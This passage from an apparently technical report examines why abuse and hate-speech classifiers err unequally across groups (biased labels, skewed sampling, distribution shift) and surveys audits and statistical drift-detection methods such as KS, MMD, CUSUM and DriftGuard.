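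BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users. Meta also left up more rule-breaking content in Hebrew, largely because it had no working Hebrew classifier and had recently lost Hebrew-speaking moderators. Hebrew was the less-resourced language in this respect, but this also meant that no classifier was wrongly flagging Hebrew speakers' posts. A Palestinian could be harmed both when Meta removed their harmless post in Arabic and when it left up an attack in Hebrew.

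Some of the findings fit the distribution-shift argument. Cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, partly because that dialect is less common. BSR also thought human reviewers who didn't understand the dialect had probably mislabeled some of the training data, which would reduce accuracy even without a shift.

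The review could not establish that the classifiers' error rates rose during the crisis, or that they rose more for Palestinians. No data were available on how much content in each country broke the rules, and BSR published no error rates because it judged Meta's internal data unsuitable for detailed disclosure. Some of the causes it identified did not involve classifiers. For example, Meta's rules against praising designated terrorist organisations made no exception for Hamas's role as the government of Gaza, and a contractor's employee mistakenly blocked searches for #AlAqsa, a hashtag people were using for one of Islam's holiest sites.

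Meta (2025) reported in its final update that it had fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. In November 2024, it launched a system that detects Arabic dialects and sends posts to moderators who are likely to understand them. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update gives no error rates. The company also decided not to track the prevalence of attacks on each protected characteristic, citing limited resources.

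## Biased labels as a rival explanation

Biased labels can cause unequal errors without a distribution shift. If annotators marked harmless posts by a minority as abusive, a classifier trained on those labels will flag similar posts from its first day in use, even if the deployment data match the development data exactly. Labelling new text from the site would not help unless the annotators judged such posts differently.

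*Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) divides this label bias into two kinds and distinguishes both from skewed sampling. Annotators may misjudge texts, for instance because they don't know a dialect, or the task may define abuse too vaguely. Skewed sampling can cause unequal errors even when every label is right, as when a classifier learns to treat mentions of a group as a sign of abuse. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) notes that a classifier may likewise learn to associate a dialect with abuse, even from perfect labels.

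### Labels on African American English

The best-known evidence concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect that many African Americans use. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two tweet datasets, the 2017 Davidson dataset and the larger Founta dataset. Neither records who wrote the tweets, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect with a model built from geolocated tweets and US census data.

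The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the "offensive" label in the Davidson data (0.42) and the "abusive" label in the Founta data (about 0.35). These correlations do not prove the labels were wrong, because keyword searches may have picked out AAE tweets that really were offensive.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets from the same dataset, so there was no distribution shift. "White-aligned" tweets use language typical of white areas.

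| Dataset | Error | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Wrongly classed as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta | Wrongly classed as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson | Wrongly classed as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Wrongly classed as harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The gap is large, but the annotators' mistakes cannot directly account for it, because the researchers counted errors against the annotators' own labels. The classifier put AAE tweets in the offensive class that even these annotators had not, although some of those tweets carried the "hate speech" label instead. The classifier had probably learned to treat the dialect as a sign of offensiveness. If most AAE tweets in a dataset are labelled offensive, the dialect itself raises a tweet's score. Both mislabelling and keyword searches can increase the share of AAE tweets with that label.

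Sap and colleagues tested annotators directly by having crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group called AAE tweets offensive.

| Question | Text only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
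| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same in each condition, so their content cannot explain the difference. However, the informed workers were also told in the instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, so some may have been following a hint. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may not have understood AAE even when they knew a tweet was written in it.

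Other studies also found that labels depend on who gives them. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of US raters, grouped by self-described identity, label the same comments. The raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they labeled comments related to identity.

Labels also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that white annotators and liberal annotators rated AAE tweets as slightly more racist than tweets containing ordinary swearing. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises the same research as finding that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Biased labels can therefore lead a classifier both to flag a group's harmless speech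 and to miss abuse aimed at the group.

### Five Twitter datasets

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets, then ran the classifiers on separate tweets by users whose language was mostly typical of Black or of white areas. The first three columns of figures below cover all these tweets. The last two give the same ratio for tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "a", which many African Americans use casually, and for tweets containing "bitch".

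| Dataset and class | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio | Ratio, n-word | Ratio, "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem, sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Davidson, hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Founta, hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
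| Founta, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Most ratios fall towards 1 when the tweets contain the same word, which suggests that word choice explains much of the gap. But the Davidson and Founta classifiers flagged nearly every tweet containing either word, so their flagging rates could hardly differ between dialects. Even the 2.7 for "bitch" mostly reflects which kind of flag tweets received rather than whether they were flagged.

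These two words cannot explain the whole gap. The n-word spelling appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if the classifiers flagged every such tweet, the two words would add only about 3 percentage points to the gap. Counting both classes, the gap was 14 points for the Davidson classifier and 15 for the Founta classifier. The rest could come from other words, grammar or real differences in how much abuse the tweets contained. Davidson and colleagues could not rule out real differences, because nobody had labelled the tweets for abuse.

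"Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets" lists both sampling and annotators as possible sources of the bias. Choosing better-informed annotators may not be enough to remove it. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the Waseem dataset, yet a classifier trained on it still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned tweets.

The classifiers in both 2019 studies are now obsolete. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran a similar test on toxic-bert, a publicly available BERT classifier trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for 10,000 AAE tweets and 0.15 for 10,000 in standard American English. The average "identity hate" scores were 0.046 and 0.005.

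Ghimire calculated false positive rates by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, and a model rather than a person had identified the dialects. Toxic-bert is an older model with a recommended successor, which Ghimire did not test. The tweets came from a different source than the training comments, so the gap could reflect label bias, skewed sampling or unfamiliar text. Ghimire blames the scarcity of AAE in the training data, but did not vary that data in the benchmark.

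### Telling the causes apart

Three tests can help separate the causes. The table shows what each cause predicts when it acts alone.

| Test | Biased labels | Skewed sampling, correct labels | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel held-out development texts with informed annotators | The gap between groups is larger under the new labels | The gap is about the same under both sets of labels | Little or no gap under either set |
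| Compare the gap before and after release | Already present, stays about the same | Already present, stays about the same | Widens after release |
| Keep the content fixed and change the dialect or identity | Scores change | Scores change | Scores change if the dialect or identity was rare in the development data |

A made-up example shows why relabelling matters. Suppose the original annotators labelled 300 of 1,000 held-out posts in a dialect as abusive, but informed annotators agree on only 200 of those. The classifier flags 85% of the 300 posts and 5% of the other 700. By the original labels, its false positive rate is 5%. By the informed labels, 800 posts are harmless, and the classifier wrongly flags 85 of the 100 mislabelled posts and 35 of the other 700, so its false positive rate is 120/800, or 15%.

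If the rate for everyone else's posts is 5% under both sets of labels, the original test shows no gap and the informed one shows a gap of 10 points. Now suppose that after release, the same informed annotators find rates of 22% for the dialect and 7% for other posts. The gap of 15 points has three parts:

gap after release = gap by original labels + change from relabelling + change since release = 0 + 10 + 5

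This works only if the annotators apply the same rules to both sets of posts. None of the studies in this section made all three measurements on one classifier.

A developer can also train two classifiers on the same texts with different labels, as Goyal and colleagues did with their three pools. Any consistent difference in scores must then come from the labels.

Informed labels are hard to obtain. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took 109 templates from tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and filled them with LGBTQ+ slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether each text would be harmful if its author belonged to the targeted group, and whether it would be harmful if its author did not. Five language models did worst on texts that showed signs of being written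 by a group member, with F1 scores of at most 0.24.

This result probably exaggerates the models' typical error rate. The researchers chose tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic, so the templates over-represent text that confuses classifiers. F1 also depends on prevalence. If 14% of the texts were harmful, a model that flagged everything would score about 0.24.

Changing the dialect while keeping the content fixed has its own difficulties. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used rules to translate prompts and replies into AAE, then tested 17 reward models on them. Reward models score a chatbot's replies during training and are not abuse classifiers. On average, they agreed with human preferences four percentage points less often after the translation.

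All 17 models also gave higher average scores to the original replies than to the translated ones. But on pairs that people had written or translated, only six models scored the standard version higher, while nine scored the AAE version significantly higher. The lack of prompts in the human-written pairs may have affected those scores, but awkward automatic translations may also have affected the earlier ones. AAE speakers had rated one set of the translation rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

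### When a dialect is both rare and mislabelled

The causes can also make each other worse. Suppose a training set contains only 100 harmless posts in a dialect, and annotators wrongly mark 25 of them as abusive. The classifier has few other examples to learn from, so it wrongly flags 25% of harmless posts in the dialect.

If speakers of the dialect write 0.5% of the harmless posts on a site, the classifier wrongly flags about 13 of their posts in every 10,000 harmless posts. If they write 20%, it wrongly flags 500. The error rate comes from the biased labels, but more people are affected on the second site because of a subpopulation shift.

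Fixing only one cause may not be enough. Adding 2,000 posts labelled by the same annotators would teach the classifier the annotators' mistakes more reliably, and correcting the labels on the original 100 posts would still leave it with very few examples.

Rarity is probably not the main cause of the gaps for AAE. Sabadin and colleagues argue that a shortage of data cannot be the only problem, because AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most data. AAE could still be rare within a particular English dataset. But it was over-represented in the Davidson dataset, where much of it was labeled offensive, and that dataset still produced the largest gaps of the five.

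### Commercial services

Audits test finished systems from the outside. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services in 2024, and the table shows how often these services wrongly flagged harmless texts and missed hateful ones. It covers two of the audit's four datasets: ToxiGen, where most of the hate is implicit, and HateXplain, whose short posts are more explicit.

| Service | ToxiGen, wrongly flagged | ToxiGen, missed | HateXplain, wrongly flagged | HateXplain, missed |
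|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 52% | 44% | 20% |
| Google | 39% | 36% | 77% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 16% | 64% | 61% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 33% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective | 1% | 75% | 42% | 21% |

(OpenAI's published accuracy on ToxiGen, 70.3%, implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts, so the 33% may be a misprint.)

The services missed more hate when it was implicit and wrongly flagged more harmless texts in HateXplain. An auditor who used only one of these datasets would misjudge which error is more common.

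The researchers also read a sample of 928 apparent false positives and 1,086 apparent false negatives. Counter speech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives, and reclaimed slurs up to 10%. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the false negatives.

Chance and Chang tested newer systems on 300 posts containing slurs, using labels from members of the targeted communities. None of the eight language models and moderation systems reliably agreed with those labels, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. The moderation systems did about as well as the language models. But the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task, so some of the disagreement may come from missing context.

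### Twitter's audit of its own model

Twitter's audit is especially useful because it examined a model the company had trained on tweets from its own platform. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022) studied a model that detected "marginal abuse", meaning posts that come close to breaking the rules. Twitter used the model to stop high-scoring tweets from being recommended to people who did not follow the author, but not to delete them.

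The training data combined two samples: about 387,000 tweets drawn at random in proportion to their views, and 128,000 that had high abuse scores or were likely to be reported. About 2% of the first sample was abusive, compared with 30% of the second. Five annotators judged each tweet.

The researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict from a tweet's words whether the first model would wrongly flag it. The most predictive words included identity terms such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Black"; reclaimed slurs; words common in counter speech, such as "racist"; and place names such as "Palestine". The researchers did not need to guess anyone's race or dialect, but they also could not measure error rates for groups of speakers.

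Skewed sampling is a plausible cause of these errors, because the second sample over-represented abusive tweets containing these words. Twitter tried to correct this by adding about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets with these words. A move to a new platform cannot explain the errors, because the model was trained on Twitter's own traffic.

The gap between the best and worst keywords narrowed from 0.317 to 0.264 on BPSN AUC, a metric that falls when harmless tweets containing a keyword score too high. But BPSN AUC got worse for some keywords, and the researchers could not explain why. Average precision fell slightly, from 0.657 to 0.645.

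Biased labels could be one reason for the unequal performance. If annotators mistake reclaimed slurs for abuse, adding more tweets they labelled will not fix the problem. Yee and colleagues say that the annotations probably have biases of their own, but they did not have anyone relabel the tweets.

### Swapping the identity in a sentence

Hartmann and colleagues also replaced words for dominant groups with words for marginalised ones and kept the rest of each sentence the same. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores on every service. The average increase was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". Words for Latino people usually lowered the scores slightly.

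Google's service had very high false positive rates on texts about Muslims, but swapping in words for Muslims had no large effect on its output. The researchers suggest that the service may have been reacting to related words such as "Islam". A swap test measures only the effect of the words it changes, so it can miss a bias that depends on other words about the same group.

Wang and Song used HateCheck templates that are identical except for the group they name. Changing the group reversed the verdict for at least one group in 10.5% of hateful templates for the least consistent of the four language models, and in 0.9% for the most consistent. One of the models wrongly flagged 10.4% of all the harmless HateCheck texts about Black people, but most of those errors were on reclaimed slurs. On the identical templates, its excess error for Black people was 3.6 percentage points.

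Adding HateCheck's definition of hate to the prompt did not close the gap in missed hate against women, and it raised one model's excess rate of missed hate against immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition does not list immigration status, and in several cases the model's written explanation was that immigrants were not on the list. A flaw in the written rules can therefore create unequal errors without any new training data or labels.

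Some errors in the study may be disagreements about what counts as hate. All four models got the same 26 texts wrong, about ten times as many as expected by chance. In 24 of these texts, the models flagged abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck does not treat as protected.

### Why an audit cannot identify the cause

Suppose the word "gay" raises the abuse score by the same amount on two services. At one company, annotators marked harmless comments by gay people as abusive. At the other, annotators labelled everything correctly, but most of the comments containing the word were attacks. A swap test would give the same result for both, although the first company needs new labels and the second needs more harmless comments containing the word. An auditor needs the training texts and labels to tell the two cases apart, and outside auditors rarely have access to them.

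The audit's labels can also be wrong. When Hartmann and colleagues read their sample of errors, they judged that 2% to 13% of each service's apparent false positives were hateful and that 7% to 12% of the apparent false negatives were not hateful.

A single audit also cannot show that a gap has widened since release. The researchers repeated their main tests a few months later and got consistent results. They used the same texts both times, so the repeat could reveal changes in the services but not in what people were writing.

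## Detecting that the incoming text has changed

To find out whether people on a site have started to write differently, operators compare recent posts with older ones, which they can do without labels. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Save a reference sample of posts from a period when the classifier worked acceptably.
2. Turn each post into numbers. These can be the classifier's own score or an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
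3. Collect a window of recent posts, such as the last 10,000, and calculate how far their numbers are from those of the reference sample.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance is larger than chance would normally produce.

The reference sample should come from the site itself, because enriched training data would set off the alarm on the first day.

### What each test can see

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one number per post, such as the abuse score. Writing F(z) for the share of posts that score z or less, the KS distance is the largest gap between the two samples at any score:

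D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

If 90% of reference posts but only 84% of recent ones score 0.3 or less, D is at least 0.06. For samples of n and m posts, chance alone produces a distance above the following critical value only 5% of the time:

critical distance ≈ 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n · m))

With 10,000 posts in each sample, this is about 0.019.

The test can detect any kind of change in the distribution of scores, but not changes in the text that leave that distribution the same. If the classifier gives a new form of abuse the same low scores as ordinary posts, it will miss that abuse and D will hardly change.

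The KS test is also poor at detecting changes in rare, high-scoring posts. If abuse doubles from 1% to 2% of posts and nothing else changes, D can rise by at most 0.01, about half the critical distance. Counting flagged posts works better. With a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the share of flagged posts rises from 5.75% to 6.5%, and with samples of 10,000 a difference of about 0.7 points is statistically significant.

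*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, reports that industry monitoring tools have converged on KS for continuous values and the Population Stability Index for categories. The index is:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

For the same rise in flags, the population stability index is about 0.001. A common rule of thumb treats any value below 0.1 as stable, so an operator who followed it would miss a doubling of abuse.

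Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. It uses a measure of similarity, k, that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

MMD² = average k within the reference sample + average k within the new sample − 2 × average k between the samples

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) compares two samples of posts by adding the average similarity within each sample and subtracting twice the average similarity between them. If nothing has changed, posts from different samples are as similar as posts from the same sample, and MMD² is close to zero. If the averages are 0.40 and 0.42 within the samples and 0.38 between them, MMD² is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.06. To judge whether that could be chance, one shuffles the posts between the samples many times and counts how often the recalculated MMD² is at least 0.06.

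Given enough data, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect any change in the distribution of embeddings, including a new topic that does not affect the abuse scores. It does not show which posts are responsible, and it misses any change the embeddings do not capture. It compares every pair of posts, so ten times as many posts require about a hundred times as much computation.

A domain classifier learns to tell reference posts from recent ones. Operators train it on half of each sample and test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, its accuracy should be near 50%, so an accuracy clearly above that is evidence of a shift. With 1,000 test posts, about 53% is enough. It can also rank posts by how new they look, so that a person can read the top ones. But it may succeed for trivial reasons, such as recent posts mentioning this month's date.

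*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) presents a method intended to filter out such trivial changes. The method compares how much each feature contributed to the model's predictions on old and new data, so changes in a feature the model ignores should not affect the result. The experiments used tabular data, such as census records, rather than text.

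None of these tests can detect concept shift if the posts themselves stay the same.

### A comparison on images

Rabanser and colleagues compared these tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles. They altered 10%, 50% or all of the test images by adding noise, rotating and zooming, or making small changes designed to fool a classifier. They created other shifts by removing images of one class or combining several changes. They then drew between 10 and 10,000 images and checked whether each test detected the shift at the 5% significance level. The table shows the share of shifts that some of the methods detected.

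| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on the classifier's scores | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Chi-squared test on predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

Tests on the classifier's scores did best overall, although in theory they are only sure to work for label shift.

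The scores probably worked well partly because they reduce each image to ten numbers, one per class, while a digit has 784 pixels. Testing more numbers separately makes a false alarm more likely, so the researchers divided the 5% significance level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). This set the threshold at 0.5% for each score but about 0.006% for each pixel. Training also teaches a classifier to respond to the features that separate the classes, and many of the simulated changes disturbed those features. Predicted classes alone did worse because they discard the classifier's confidence, and the domain classifier did worse because it had only half of each sample to learn from.

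The advantage may be smaller for abuse detection, where a classifier often returns a single score, so there are fewer outputs in which a shift could appear. The shift most similar to a change in the prevalence of abuse, removing images of one class, was also among the hardest to detect. The KS test on the scores detected it 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% of the time with 10,000. With 1,000 images, the same test detected shifts 84% of the time when they affected every image, but 54% of the time when they affected only a tenth.

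### Tests on text

Rabanser and colleagues left text to future work, and early attempts to apply the same tests to it had mixed results. *DetAIL* (2022) cites a 2021 study by Feldhans and colleagues, who tried detectors designed for simple sensor readings on document embeddings and concluded that text needed its own detectors. In *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023), both KS and MMD detected drift at every level tested, but with one kind of embedding, MMD also detected drift where there was none.

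*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a test that needs less computation than MMD. The test finds each reference text's nearest neighbours among all the reference and incoming texts, and counts how many of those neighbours are also reference texts. With 1,000 texts in each sample and one neighbour per text, the count should be about 500 if nothing has changed, and higher if the samples have moved apart. The test was competitive with MMD at distinguishing human-written from machine-written text, and it could handle samples too large for MMD to fit in memory.

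*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment, which used four classifiers that screen prompts to language models. Each run consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or prompts in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English. A KS test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference.

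All 800 runs eventually set off an alarm, but in 106 the alarm came before the change or also sounded on an unchanged stream. With windows of 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Paraphrased requests took 28 prompts to detect with DeBERTa but 86 with ShieldGemma, so the same change can be easier to detect in one classifier's scores than in another's.

These were easy changes to detect, because the traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. Leong also simulated streams in which only some of the prompts changed. KS detected the change in at least 80% of runs only when 20% or more of the prompts were new. Another method, CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time. Writing z_t for how many standard deviations the latest score is above normal, it keeps a running total and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit:

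S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5)

CUSUM took about 930 prompts to detect a change affecting 4% of prompts. On most platforms, a new form of abuse would make up far less than 4% of posts.

### When only a small group's posts change

A large change in posts by or about a minority can be hard to detect in the scores for all posts. Suppose a group supplies 1% of posts, and the distribution of its scores shifts by a KS distance of 0.3. This could happen if the share of its posts scoring above the threshold rose from 6% to 36%. The group's shift can change the KS distance for all posts by at most 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003.

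| Posts compared | Largest distance the shift can add | 5% critical distance |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.019 |
| The group's 100 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The test on all posts will not detect the change. Counting flags over the whole site would not reveal it either, since the overall flag rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. Each sample would need about 410,000 posts for 0.003 to reach the critical distance. A separate test on the group's 100 posts will usually detect the change.

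Operators can make the separate test more sensitive by saving more of the group's older posts. With 2,000 reference posts and 100 recent ones, the critical distance falls from 0.19 to 0.14.

Even with true labels, an operator who tracks only overall errors can miss a change that affects a small subgroup. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, tested four detectors that track a model's error rate, using artificial loan applications in which the approval rule changed for one random subgroup. The detectors were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up at least about 10% of the data, but missed many changes in smaller subgroups. In one example, accuracy on a subgroup with 2% of the data fell to zero while overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

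*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* instead monitors each subgroup separately. Its method, DriftInspector, lists every combination of attributes that is common enough in the training data, such as women under 36 who work in the private sector. It then divides the change in each subgroup's accuracy by the uncertainty of that change. Writing μ for the estimated accuracy and ν for its variance:

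t = |μ_ref − μ_new| / √(ν_ref + ν_new)

DriftInspector raises an alarm if t exceeds a chosen limit for any subgroup. But it needs true labels and attributes for every example, and it doesn't check subgroups below the minimum size, which may include the smallest minorities.

Most posts come with no such attributes. A site can find posts about a group by searching for its name, but the search will miss posts that use a new code word for the group, so the monitor may miss the kind of change it is meant to detect. Finding posts written by a group's members is even harder.

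Privacy rules can also limit what operators see. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that monitors structured descriptions of queries instead of the queries themselves, deployed in a service with hundreds of millions of users. This protects users' privacy, but such a monitor can track a group only if the descriptions identify it.

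### False alarms and repeated testing

Testing each group separately produces more false alarms. At the 5% level, a site that tests 20 groups every day should expect one false alarm a day when nothing has changed. The site can require stronger evidence, but then it will miss smaller shifts. The table shows the critical distance for a group with 100 posts in each sample.

| Aim | Significance level per test | Critical distance |
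|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a false alarm in one test | 5% | 0.19 |
| At most a 5% chance of any false alarm among 20 groups on one day | 0.25% | 0.26 |
| One false alarm a year on average, with 20 groups tested daily | 0.014% | 0.31 |

With the strictest threshold, the test would often miss the shift of 0.3 in the earlier example. Combining two days of posts in each sample would lower the critical distance to about 0.22, but the alarm would come later.

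Another approach is to design a test that operators can check continuously. Leong tried one that works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each score s_t:

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t (s_t − μ₀))

Here μ₀ is the normal average score, and λ_t is the size of the bet, which the program chooses before seeing the score. If the average has not changed, wealth does not grow on average, and an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee requires the true value of μ₀, but in practice operators have to estimate it. In Leong's simulations, estimating it from 500 scores raised the false-alarm rate from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%.

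These calculations assume that unchanged posts behave like random draws from a fixed distribution, but real traffic varies by hour and topic. When Leong replaced uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate was near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not find out why the runs differed.

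Some subjects also change faster than others. *Comment-level Topic Drift Analysis in the Reddit Corpus* (2026) tracked how the embeddings of comments on each topic moved over time. Politics and conspiracy theories moved furthest, while food and music barely moved. A single threshold for every topic would therefore raise more alarms about groups that feature in political arguments, even if the classifier made no more mistakes about them.

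With enough data, a test will also detect differences that do not matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between MNIST's original training and test images, partly because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but they judged it harmless. A positive result shows only that the data have changed, and finding out whether accuracy has fallen takes further work.

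It is hard to say how well monitoring works outside experiments. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Only nine evaluated it in a live system, and 45 included no formal evaluation.

### DriftGuard

Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, combined several monitors for a toxicity classifier and retrained the classifier when any of them passed its threshold. One monitor compares how often short sequences of characters occur in the old and new text, using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the frequencies match. Another tracks the classifier's uncertainty, which is highest when its score p is 0.5:

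H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The other monitors track toxicity scores, flags, missed abuse and attacks on identity groups. The researchers tested the system on two shifts. In one, they trained a classifier on earlier Civil Comments data and applied it to 6,500 comments from 2017. In the other, they trained it on Jigsaw's toxic-comment data and applied it to 3,000 texts from DynaHate, a dataset in which people deliberately wrote examples that are difficult for classifiers. The table shows the change in each monitor, with alarms in bold.

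| Monitor | Needs human labels | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text distance | No | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Average uncertainty | No | 0.03 | +0.007 | **+0.219** |
| Average toxicity score | No | 0.03 | −0.001 | **+0.141** |
| Share of comments flagged | No | not stated | −0.001 | **+0.165** |
| Share of comments attacking an identity | Yes | 0.005 | **+0.033** | not available |
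| Average identity-attack rating | Yes | 0.01 | **+0.031** | not available |
| Share of comments that are toxic but missed | Yes | 0.005 | **+0.012** | **+0.131** |

Xin and colleagues conclude that monitoring the text as a whole can miss changes that matter for safety. But on Civil Comments, only the monitors that used human labels raised an alarm, so a live system without those labels would have detected nothing.

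The text monitor's lack of alarms also depends on its threshold of 0.30, which the researchers chose as an operating point rather than deriving it from the scores chance would produce. Even the shift from Jigsaw's comments to DynaHate scored below 0.30. A test with a calibrated threshold might have detected both shifts.

After an alarm, the researchers retrained the classifier on 800 recent examples. In choosing them, they favoured toxic comments with low scores, harmless comments with high scores and comments the classifier was uncertain about. The table shows the results before and after retraining. The false positive rates are calculated from the published recall, accuracy and share of missed toxic comments.

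| | Civil Comments, before | Civil Comments, after | DynaHate, before | DynaHate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.5% | 87.8% | 71.1% | 85.2% |
| False positive rate | 22% | 21% | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy | 81.5% | 83.3% | 55.7% | 60.1% |

On Civil Comments, the updated classifier caught slightly more abuse without flagging more harmless comments. On DynaHate, recall rose by a large amount, but the classifier also flagged more harmless texts, and macro F1 barely changed (from 0.533 to 0.534). About 55% of the DynaHate texts were hateful, so flagging every text would have given an accuracy of about 55%.

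Part of the gain in recall may come from the new threshold rather than the retraining. The researchers set the updated classifier's threshold on new data, aiming for 85% recall, but kept the threshold they had set for the original classifier on old data. Resetting the original classifier's threshold in the same way would have shown how much the retraining contributed.

Xin and colleagues also report that their selection of examples raised recall more than a random selection with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, which reached 85.0% on Civil Comments and 81.7% on DynaHate. This comparison is doubtful because the published figures are inconsistent. Dividing missed toxic comments as a share of all test comments by one minus recall gives the share of test comments that are toxic. On Civil Comments, this is 50% for the original classifier and for the researchers' update, but 33% for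 the classifier updated with the random selection, although all three should have been tested on the same comments.

The update also requires labels, because picking out toxic comments with low scores requires knowing which comments are toxic. For live systems, Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews by moderators or disagreement between models, but did not test them. Moderators mostly review posts that a classifier has flagged or a user has reported, so their decisions would leave out much of the abuse that the classifier misses.

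## Measuring how much performance was lost, and for whom

A drift alarm shows that the incoming texts have changed, but the classifier may be as accurate as before. During a football tournament, for example, a site might receive thousands of extra posts about matches and classify nearly all of them correctly. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then ran it on records from each later half-year. Its performance barely fell, yet standard drift tests raised more false alarms than the researchers' own monitor did.

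The opposite can also happen, since a change of rules can add errors without changing the posts. Writing ŷ(x) for the classifier's decision on text x:

error rate = Σ_x P(x) · P(y ≠ ŷ(x) | x)

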